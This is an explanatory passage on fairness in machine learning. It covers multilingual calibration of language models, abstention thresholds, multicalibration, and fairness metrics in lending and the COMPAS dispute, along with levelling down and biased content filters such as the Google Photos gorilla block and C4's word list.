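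Meta does not disclose how much of Llama 3's training text is in each language, so Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Languages with more text had lower, and so better, Brier scores (a rank correlation of −0.59) and higher AUCs (0.66). But the Brier score also reflects accuracy, and the ECE hardly varied with the amount of text. On the 15-language test, it averaged 23.0 percent for languages with little text and 21.7 percent for those with a lot. Yoruba, which has very little, had the lowest ECE of any language except English, at 8.2 percent. Llama 3 answered only 27 percent of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, and its confidence was about as low.

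A comparison of Qwen2.5 with its successor, Qwen3, also gives mixed results. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages, and Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 119. The difference in ECE between English and other languages fell from 5.5 to 1.6 points, but the difference in AUC rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. Outside English, Qwen3's confidence was closer to its accuracy than Qwen2.5's was, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones less well than in English. The two models also differ in other ways, so the extra text may not have caused either change.

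Calibration in a language can get worse even if the amount of text in it stays the same. Developers usually give a language model further training on examples of instructions and good responses, mostly in widely used languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised models' confidence in Yoruba but not their accuracy, although the examples included no Yoruba. One small model's expected calibration error (ECE) across 42 languages rose from 0.05 to 0.32. With label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of each example and requires no text in the neglected languages, it was only 0.04.

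Zhou and colleagues found another fix that needs no retraining. They took Llama 3's confidence from layers before the final one, choosing the layers separately for each language. This cut the average ECE from 22.4 to 6.0 percent and raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. The earlier layers evidently contained useful information about the answers in those languages that was missing from the final scores.

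### Adding Tamil to the training data

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed the training data directly in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. They studied decision models, language models that return a probability for each of several options so that other software can act on it. In 25 such models, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average in 13 other languages than in English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

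The researchers then trained their own versions from three base models, using 24,000 examples each time. They replaced some of the English examples with Tamil ones and measured how much lower accuracy was in Tamil than in English.

| Base model | No Tamil examples | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 19.6 points | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15.3 points | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6 points | 4.8 | 5.4 |

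The first 2,000 examples helped the two Qwen models more than the next 6,000, which fits the learning curves in earlier sections. Gemma 4 had little to gain because it was already much better at Tamil before this training. Most of the difference between the models therefore came from their original training, and a few thousand examples could not make up for it. Adding more languages to the training data had no consistent effect on overconfidence.

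Some skills improved in Tamil without Tamil examples. Training Qwen3.8 on English math problems raised its accuracy on Tamil ones from 56 to 84 percent, a gain that counting Tamil examples would not have revealed.

Du and colleagues also found that tests translated by AI can make the gap look smaller. On one set of reading questions, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in Tamil than in English when people had translated the test, but only 6.2 points lower when a language model had. They suggest that the AI translations stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for the models.

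### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Many systems answer when the model is confident and otherwise pass the case to a person. This reduces errors only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, cites a 2021 finding by Jones and colleagues that abstaining this way can widen accuracy gaps between groups. The table shows how this can happen with 1,000 questions from each group and the same confidence threshold for both.

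| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 90% | 80% |
| Questions the model answers itself | 800 | 800 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 97% | 82% |
| Errors that reach the user | 24 | 144 |
| Errors passed to a person | 76 | 56 |

Both groups get more accurate answers than before, but the gap between them grows from 10 to 15 points. Group B at first had twice as many errors as group A and now has six times as many. A report that combined the groups would show only that accuracy on answered questions had risen from 85 to 89.5 percent.

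Du and colleagues measured a similar problem. For each model, they chose the confidence threshold at which 95 percent of the accepted English answers were right. At the same threshold, only 90 percent of the accepted Tamil answers were right, which is twice the error rate. A separate threshold for Tamil can restore 95 percent accuracy, but the models then answer only 60 percent of the Tamil questions, compared with 85 percent of the English ones. Tamil speakers would more often have to wait for a person to answer, if someone who reads Tamil is available. Setting a separate threshold also requires labeled examples, although about 200 per language were nearly enough.

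The loss is much larger in the African languages that Grimbly studied. Seven open models answered multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, and they were about half as accurate in the African languages. If a model had to keep its error rate as low as in English, it could answer 7.6 percent of the African-language questions. If its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 51 percent, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall. Recalibrating each language reduced the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not let the models answer any more questions, because it left their answers in the same order of confidence.

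It is hard to tell how much of the poor ranking is due to language and how much to difficulty. The AUC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, but it was only 0.54 for the hardest tenth of the English questions. When Grimbly used a set of hard English questions on which accuracy matched that in the African languages, the AUC gap almost disappeared. When he compared questions that were equally hard in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. Larger models did not close the accuracy gap. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55 to 82 percent in English but only from 30 to 39 percent in the African languages.

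Stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages stated confidence was clearly worse, with an ECE of 0.56 compared with 0.43 for token probability. A developer who compared the two only in English would have no reason to avoid stated confidence.

Ordinary users don't apply a confidence threshold and often judge an answer by its wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o, a 2024 model, worded its answers with strong certainty, 11 percent were wrong in English and 18 percent were wrong in Mandarin. People who trust confident wording equally in both languages will accept more wrong answers in Mandarin.

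None of these studies tests dialects. A separate threshold for each language might not help dialect speakers, since a system would usually apply the same threshold to everyone who writes in that language. A proper test would need questions written by speakers of the dialect, because machine translation can make a test too easy.

### Multicalibrated scores for language models

A developer can apply multicalibration to a language model by defining groups of prompts and answers. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies it to scores that estimate the probability that an answer is made up. If medical questions are one of the groups, a score of 0.2 should mean that about 20 percent of the medical answers with that score are made up, whatever the rate for other topics. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) also uses the reasoning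 that the model writes before its answer.

As in other uses of multicalibration, the guarantee is weaker for rare groups, because the 2024 paper allows larger errors for groups that make up less of the data. Some groups are also hard to identify. A system can easily pick out medical questions, but it usually has no record of a user's age or first language.

Multicalibration can also improve decisions. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. When the correction raises a score from below 0.5 to above it, the verdict changes from "bad" to "good". If the new scores are calibrated on exactly the answers whose verdicts changed this way, at least half of those answers are good, so the new verdicts are right at least as often as the old ones.

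### Estimating how common something is

Researchers also use language models to estimate proportions, such as the share of posts about politics. They can have a model score every post and then average the scores. Calibration makes a large difference to the result. In one simulation in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), where the true share was 20 percent, raw scores gave an estimate of 39.7 percent and calibrated scores gave 20.4 percent.

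Scores that are calibrated in one population can give a wrong estimate in another. Suppose 70 percent of posts about cities and 30 percent of posts about farming are political, and a model gives every post a 0.5 probability of being political. If the two topics are equally common, the scores are calibrated overall and the estimate that 50 percent of posts are political is correct. In a country where 90 percent of the posts are about cities and the rest are about farming, the true share is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 percent, but the estimate is still 50 percent. Scores of 0.7 for city posts and 0.3 for farming posts, which are calibrated within each topic, would give the right estimate in both cases.

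Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* that multicalibration is enough to remove this bias when populations differ only in their mix of cases. In their simulation, the error of standard methods grew as the populations diverged, while the multicalibrated estimate's error stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced the bias in estimates of employment across US states and in a language model's classification of political texts from four countries. Multicalibration would not help if the same kind of text were more political in one country than in another and the model had no information about the country.

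Calibrating separately for many groups leaves fewer labeled examples for each, so a single calibration can work better when a score means much the same in every group. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), which describes a system for measuring online content, found that one calibration worked well across countries. It warns that one calibration may not suit every topic. For example, at the same score, AI-generated images may be more common among posts about art than among posts about home decoration.

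Linder and colleagues advise that the calibration data cover the main ways the populations may differ. The data used to correct a model can also have a representation gap. If a researcher calibrates the scores with texts from three countries and applies them to a fourth, the estimate for the fourth depends on how much its texts resemble those from the other three.

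## Comparing error rates and decisions after training

Post-hoc fairness metrics compare a model's decisions across groups, either by how often each group gets a favorable decision or by how often the model is wrong about each group. In lending, for example, they compare decisions to approve or deny loans rather than the scores behind those decisions, which most borrowers never learn.

### Definitions and the four-fifths rule

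Hardt and colleagues compare three conditions, which in lending come to this:

- Demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of applicants in every group.
- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share in every group, so false negative rates are equal.
- Equalized odds: the lender meets equal opportunity and also approves the same share of defaulters in every group, so false positive rates are equal too.

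Demographic parity is the easiest of the three conditions to check because it requires no data on outcomes. But a lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and almost at random in another, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen naturally when the training data contain few or no examples of a group, so demographic parity can coexist with a severe representation gap. Demographic parity also rules out perfect decisions whenever base rates differ, so a lender who approved exactly the applicants who would repay would violate it but satisfy the other two conditions.

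American employment law has long used a looser version of demographic parity. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, selecting people from one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60 percent of applicants from one group and 45 percent from another, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The employer can still defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this kind of liability, known as disparate impact. Job applicants can still bring such claims themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order could not repeal.

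The result of a four-fifths test depends on which decisions the auditor pools. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of pymetrics, a hiring platform. About 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if their success rate had matched that of the most-selected racial group for each position. Earlier audits had found no significant racial disparities because they looked at outcomes in aggregate.

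| | Group A advances | Group B advances | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 200 of 500 (40%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 1.30 |

Group B falls below the four-fifths threshold for each job but looks favored overall, because most of its members applied for the job that is easier to get.

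The figure of 29,000 probably overstates the disparity somewhat. When a position has few applicants, one group will have the highest selection rate partly by chance, and measuring the other groups against it produces a shortfall even if all groups are equally likely to be selected. Selection rates also don't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

### Calibrated scores with unequal error rates

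Error rates take outcomes into account, but they can differ between groups even when the scores are right. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each group, scores each applicant 0.8 or 0.2, and approves everyone above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 (number who repay) | 60 (48) | 20 (16) |
| People with a score of 0.2 (number who repay) | 40 (8) | 80 (16) |
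| Base rate of repayment | 56% | 32% |
| False positive rate (defaulters approved) | 12 of 44 (27%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| False negative rate (repayers refused) | 8 of 56 (14%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 80% | 80% |

The scores are calibrated within both groups, and the lender is right equally often in each. But the lender refuses half of the people in group B who would repay, and only one in seven of those in group A. This happens because group B has more people with low scores, and some people would repay even at a score of 0.2.

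Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that ties these numbers together. Let p be the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of approved borrowers who repay. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The equation follows from counting the applicants the lender approves. Approved applicants who go on to repay make up a fraction p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each of them, the lender also approves (1 − PPV) / PPV defaulters on average. Multiplying these two quantities gives the approved defaulters as a fraction of the group, and dividing by the fraction who default, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

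In the example, PPV is 0.8 in both groups, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. The first factor, p / (1 − p), is 1.27 in group A and 0.47 in group B. Even if the lender refused 14 percent of repayers in both groups and kept PPV at 0.8, the false positive rates would be 27 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B. So when base rates differ, predictive parity, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates can't all hold, except in extreme cases such as a lender that never approves a defaulter.

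Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result that involves no threshold. They require repayers to have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters to have the same average score in both groups. In the example, repayers average 0.71 in group A and 0.50 in group B, while defaulters average 0.36 in group A and 0.24 in group B.

The reason fits in a few lines. Call the repayers' average score x and the defaulters' y. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

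y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1, y is 0 and the left side is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all of these conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict explains a well-known argument over COMPAS, the risk tool whose records Asudeh and colleagues used to study coverage. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. As Chouldechova recounts, ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Among those who did, Black defendants were only about half as likely as white defendants to be labeled low-risk.

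Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that a high-risk label was right about equally often for Black and white defendants, which is predictive parity. Other critics showed that at each score, the two groups reoffended at similar rates.

Chouldechova checked these claims on records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both sides' statistics. Within two years, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended. By the equation above, if a label had the same PPV and the same false negative rate in both groups, its false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

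Some critics blamed the unequal error rates on ProPublica's cutoff, which counted any score above 4 out of 10 as high risk, and thought 7 more suitable. The rates remain clearly unequal at 7. A higher cutoff also misses more people who reoffend, and Chouldechova cites estimates that each miss costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

Which measure matters more depends partly on what happens to people labeled high-risk. Suppose they get three years in prison instead of one, and the label wrongly applies to 40 percent of Black defendants who would not reoffend and 20 percent of such white defendants. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants then serve (3 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4 years more on average than white defendants, even if the tool satisfies predictive parity. But some risk tools help officials decide who gets support, and there a false negative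 may harm the person more than a false positive.

Both sides of the dispute also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate. A record of reoffending usually begins with an arrest. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent comes from errors in the labels, and metrics computed from those labels can't reveal it.

### Why unequal error rates don't reveal a data gap

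The impossibility results hold however much data the developer has. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the true probability for every combination of recorded facts is known, and point out that this makes their result stronger. In the lending example, suppose 0.8 and 0.2 are the true chances of repayment given everything on file. A million more records from group B would not change the scores or the false negative rate of 50 percent. The groups don't differ in noise either, since every applicant's outcome has the same variance (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16).

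For a real example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues look at one of the diabetes models described earlier, which includes race and predicts risk well in every group. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent, they miss 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes but fewer than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with it. This false negative rate is higher for white patients because more of them have a risk below the cutoff, and a few of those patients have diabetes anyway. An auditor who wrongly blamed the higher rate on too little data would look for more white patients to include.

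Hardt and colleagues prove that even complete statistics on groups, outcomes and scores are not enough to determine where a disparity comes from. They construct two situations. In one, a driving record or something similar predicts the outcome, and the most accurate score also uses the person's group, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the other, income determines the chance of repayment, incomes differ between groups, and the most accurate score uses income alone. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second one fair. Both scores violate equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that the statistics are identical in the two situations. Any test based on those statistics must therefore give the same result for both scores.

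An auditor with access to the scores can check whether they account for the error rates. If group B's scores are calibrated, 16 of its 80 people with a score of 0.2 should repay, as should 16 of its 20 people with a score of 0.8. The false negative rate should then be 50 percent. If a large test found a rate of 65 percent instead, the scores would have to be miscalibrated. That would be a better reason to suspect the training data, although other faults can also cause miscalibration. A rate of 50 percent wouldn't prove the data adequate, because calibrated scores can still be uninformative.

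### Post-processing with ROC curves

Hardt and colleagues use ROC curves to explain how to choose a separate threshold for each group. A ROC curve has one point for each possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate (here, the share of repayers approved) on the vertical axis. Strict thresholds give points near the bottom left, and lenient ones give points near the top right. The better the scores separate repayers from defaulters, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner. The AUC is the area under the curve.

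Each group has its own curve. For equal opportunity, the lender picks a point at the same height on each curve, which normally takes one threshold per group. Equalized odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point, and a single threshold per group achieves that only where the curves cross. Elsewhere, the lender has to decide some cases at random. Randomness can move a group below its curve but never above it, so the only points both groups can reach are on or below both curves.

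At any given false positive rate, the lower curve therefore limits the true positive rate that both groups can share. If a model has learned little about group B, that group's curve will probably be lower throughout, and the lender can equalize the error rates only by making worse decisions about group A than group A's scores allow. Post-processing can't raise group B's curve, though better data might.

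In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the curves cross, and the most accurate decisions that satisfy equalized odds are at the crossing point. There the lender approves 56 percent of repayers and 18 percent of defaulters in each group. To do this, it approves everyone in group B with a score of 0.8 and a random 13 percent of those with 0.2. In group A, it approves a random 66 percent of people with a score of 0.8 and refuses everyone else. Because some approvals are random, two people with identical files can get different decisions.

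Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate what each condition would cost a lender. They assumed that lending is profitable when at least 82 percent of borrowers avoid default.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each racial group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
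| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity here because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender can use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity but not under equalized odds. With a single threshold, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than other borrowers who would not default. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. The exact profits are only illustrative because the data count falling 90 days behind on any account as default, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan.

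Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and more data first, and using their post-processing method only when that is no longer an option.

### Levelling down

Treating one group worse is often the most accurate way to make two groups equal. The table shows different rules applied to the same 200 applicants.

| Rule | Repayers approved, A | Repayers approved, B | Defaulters approved, A | Defaulters approved, B | Correct decisions |
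|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 86% | 50% | 27% | 6% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity, most accurate version | 50% | 50% | 16% | 6% | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity by approving more of B | 86% | 86% | 27% | 73% | 63% |
| Equalized odds, most accurate version | 56% | 56% | 18% | 18% | 71% |

In the second row, the lender refuses 20 repayers in group A whom it would otherwise have approved, and nobody in group B benefits. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first relabels some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point, further relabeling reduces accuracy too much. The developer can still narrow the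 gap by relabeling borderline white patients as low risk, but this leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to how developers choose among models. Equal opportunity requires only that the two groups' rates match, whatever their level. Developers usually choose the most accurate model whose rates are close enough to equal. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy only slightly, so that model tends to raise one group's rate a little and lower the other's.

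Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with example code from two widely used fairness toolkits. In Fairlearn, they let the decision trees grow deeper so that the model could treat groups differently, then enforced three metrics on census data. Each time, one group's rate rose while the other's fell. A reweighting example from IBM's toolkit had the same result on German credit data. These are demonstrations on standard datasets, so they don't show how often deployed systems level down. They also cite a study by Zietlow and others, which found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap by detecting fewer true cases in every group. Reports on such methods often give only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell whether one group improved or the other got worse.

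Equalizing error rates can even hurt members of both groups. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes model, giving white and Asian patients the same false negative rate of 0.7 percent would require a screening threshold of 0.9 percent risk for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients. Some white patients would get a test that isn't worthwhile for them, while an Asian patient with a 2 percent risk would miss a worthwhile one.

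The objection is weaker when places are limited. An employer with ten interviews to offer can't give one to somebody new without taking it from somebody else, whereas a hospital can screen another patient without turning one away. When places are limited, lowering one group's rate does help the other, and the loss to the overall goal can be small. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that pays for rides to court on a fixed budget, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Spending the money only to maximize attendance gets 730 more people to court, with about 30 percent of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides gets 710 more people there, a reduction many people would accept.

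Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates, so that a developer improves results for the groups below the minimum and leaves the others alone. This avoids needless harm, but it can still do harm when the scores are uninformative. If the lender had to approve at least 70 percent of repayers in each group, it would have to lend to 32 more people in group B, all with a score of 0.2. About 6 of them would repay and 26 would default, and the defaults would hurt the lender and probably most of the 26.

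### Simple thresholds against elaborate methods

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether adjusting the training data or the training procedure works better than post-processing, as many researchers had assumed. Their test covered 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly American census records. For each main census task, such as predicting income or employment, they used data on four racial groups and trained 1,000 models with 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods.

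Earlier comparisons were often unfair to post-processing. They required it to equalize error rates exactly while other methods only came close, and those methods sometimes started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt solve this with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair, drop the fairness requirement, and choose the thresholds that make its decisions most accurate, which shows how good its underlying scores are. They then pick the model with the most accurate unprocessed decisions, regardless of fairness, and post-process it to various degrees of equality. At every degree, that model matched or beat all the others on the census tasks. One of the stronger competing methods also took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

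This result does not address the levelling-down objection, because Cruz and Hardt judge a method by its accuracy at a given level of inequality between groups, the standard that Mittelstadt and colleagues blame for the problem. Cruz and Hardt also take no position on whether anyone should equalize error rates. They show that a developer who wants to do so gains little from complicated methods, at least on data of this kind. When a fairness method did produce the best model, it did so because its scores were more accurate to begin with. This is a reason to work on improving the scores, including the data behind them.

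Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text. Standard algorithms probably come close to the best possible scores on tabular data. The datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows, so they also provide little evidence about groups with a few dozen records.

Post-processing also requires the lender to know each applicant's group and use it in the decision, which may be illegal. For employment tests in the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cutoff scores by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct a disparity in selection rates. Employers can still compare those rates across groups.

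### Testing from outside

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept these metrics as a warning that a system may be harming some groups. Hardt and colleagues likewise offer their metric as a way to find problems that need a closer look, and say that passing the test doesn't prove a system is fair. Used this way, the metrics have an advantage over coverage because they measure what happens to people, and outsiders such as the pymetrics researchers can compute them without the training data.

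Outsiders can test a public system with cases they create themselves. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares how language models that accept speech respond to people with six different accents. Another language model judged the responses. One of the speech models, LFM2-Audio, averaged 0.59 points lower in helpfulness for Eastern European accents than for Southern British ones. Tone hardly varied, and 88 percent of respectfulness comparisons were ties, so a test for rudeness alone would have missed the difference in helpfulness.

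The evidence for that difference is mixed. When the judge picked the best and worst responses from 238 sets instead of scoring them one by one, the accents were almost equal. Their scores ranged from 0.151 to 0.184, where six equal accents would each get 0.167, and none differed significantly from mainstream American English. Judges can have biases too, so the researchers also asked 18 people to choose the most and least helpful responses without knowing which accent had prompted them.

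If a speech model serves some accents worse, its training data may have too few recordings of those accents, or it may recognize the words correctly but respond differently to people who sound foreign. An outsider can help distinguish these causes by having the model transcribe the same recordings. If it makes more errors with Eastern European speakers, training on more recordings of them would probably help. If its transcripts are equally accurate for every accent, the developer should look for the cause in how the model learned to respond.

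## Filters and rules applied to a model's outputs

A developer who learns that a model fails some group can retrain it on better data or, more quickly, change what users see without changing the model. In 2015, Google's new photo app labeled pictures of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google responded by blocking the app from applying that label to any picture.

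### What the blocked label left unrepaired

Two former Google employees blamed a representation gap, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said the training images included too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release.

Blocking a label fixes neither problem. Suppose the model gives a photo of a Black man a score of 0.5 for "gorilla" and 0.3 for "person", and the app displays the label with the highest score. If "gorilla" is blocked, the app displays "person", or nothing if it requires a score of at least 0.4. The app no longer displays the insult, but the model's scores have not changed. The man's photo may still be missing when he searches his collection for people, and another product that uses the same model without the block could repeat the insult. Years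 later, Google found in internal tests that its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, though the camera may have used a different model. Google fixed that problem before customers had access to the product.

The block also kept users from finding photos of some primates. For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED tested the app with 40,000 images. Searches found pandas, baboons and orangutans but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". When The New York Times tested the app in 2023, searches for baboons and orangutans failed too, so Google had apparently widened the block. Apple's photo app couldn't find most primates either.

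Google may have since repaired the model. A spokesman told The New York Times that the company had diversified its image datasets. Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a photo, responded to a picture of a gorilla with pictures of other gorillas, but no name. Outsiders can't check the model in the photo app, because blocking the word "gorilla" prevents the insulting label whether the model is good or bad. Asudeh and colleagues, who open their paper on coverage with this case, think it is better to have enough training examples in every category than to ban a word.

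### Word lists, classifiers, rewritten requests and refusals

A word list extends the idea of a blocked label by withholding any output, or rejecting any search, that contains a listed word. Lists are fast and predictable, but they don't account for context. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user's complaint that the app found none of their photos when they searched for "weed" or "cannabis". It found the pictures under "hemp", and a search for "beer" worked normally.

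A classifier is a second model that scores each output on how likely it is to be harmful. The system blocks outputs that score above a threshold, or has the main model write several responses and shows the one with the lowest score. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text.

Some image generators rewrite the user's request before the model receives it. This changes the input, but like an output filter, it alters what the user sees without changing the model.

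Developers also train language models to refuse certain requests, often by having people rate responses and training the model to produce responses like the highly rated ones. This training changes the model itself, so a trained refusal is not strictly an output filter. A user usually can't tell whether the model or a separate program declined the request.

### A filter that misreads a dialect

A classifier learns from examples, so it can have its own representation gap. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them in a dialect, and 5 percent of the outputs in each variety are harmful.

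| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 405 | 45 |
| Harmful, shown | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless, blocked | 171 | 114 |
| Harmless, shown | 8,379 | 836 |
| Share of harmful outputs blocked | 90% | 90% |
| Share of harmless outputs blocked (false positive rate) | 2% | 12% |
| Share of blocked outputs that are harmless | 30% | 72% |

The dialect accounts for 10 percent of the outputs but 40 percent of the harmless ones that the filter blocks. A report would miss this disparity if it gave only the filter's overall accuracy, which is 97 percent, and its detection rate for harmful text, which is the same in both varieties. Different base rates can't explain the disparity, because the same share of outputs is harmful in both. Raising the threshold for everyone would release some of the 114 harmless outputs blocked in the dialect, but would also let more harmful text through.

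Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* how classifiers acquire such errors. The people who label training examples are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake harmless text for toxic text. More examples labeled by the same people would repeat the mistake, so the developer needs labels from speakers of the dialect. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so classifiers learn to associate words such as "gay" and "Muslim" with toxicity. These words are a shortcut, like the rulers in photographs of skin cancer, and the developer needs harmless examples that contain them.

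Xu and colleagues tested four methods of making GPT-2, a 2019 language model, less toxic. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the words that actually come next. A method that steers the model with a toxicity classifier as it generates text multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

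An output filter that chose the least toxic of ten responses did not change the model's perplexity, because it acts only after the model has generated text. But when crowdworkers compared the responses with GPT-2's originals, all four methods, including the filter, did worse on prompts in African American English and tended to change the subject. Current models are far more capable than GPT-2, so the exact ratios no longer apply.

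*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research in which systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flag text that resembles African American English, partly because of its grammar and word choice. It also cites a finding by Mire and colleagues that reward models, which score responses during feedback training, were about 4 percent less accurate on text in African American English and often preferred the version in mainstream English. A developer who trains a language model on such scores passes their error on to the model itself, where switching off a filter can't remove it.

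### Filtering the training data

Developers also filter text and images before training. This can prevent some harmful output, but it can also remove more examples from one group than from another.

C4 is a public collection of web text that developers have used to train language models. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a list originally written to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compares the pages they kept with the ones they dropped.

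| Variety of English | Pages dropped because of the list | Share of the pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

Only 31 percent of a sample of the dropped pages were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to drop pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of these dropped pages, 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" and 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

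Based on the table, African American English would have made up about 0.11 percent of C4 without the list. The list therefore cut its share by more than a third, but most of the shortage existed before filtering. These figures rely on a dialect detector trained on tweets, and false detections can make up much of the count for a dialect this rare.

Haq and Saldías report that Deas and colleagues found that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets, and that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove it.

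OpenAI found a similar effect when it removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2. It set the filter's threshold to catch nearly all such images, and as a result most of the images it removed were false positives. The filter removed about 5 percent of the dataset in total. Captions containing "woman" became 14 percent less frequent, and those containing "man" became 6 percent less frequent. A model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men when prompted with "a ceo", whereas one trained on the unfiltered data produced some women too. OpenAI suggests that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifier may also have been biased.

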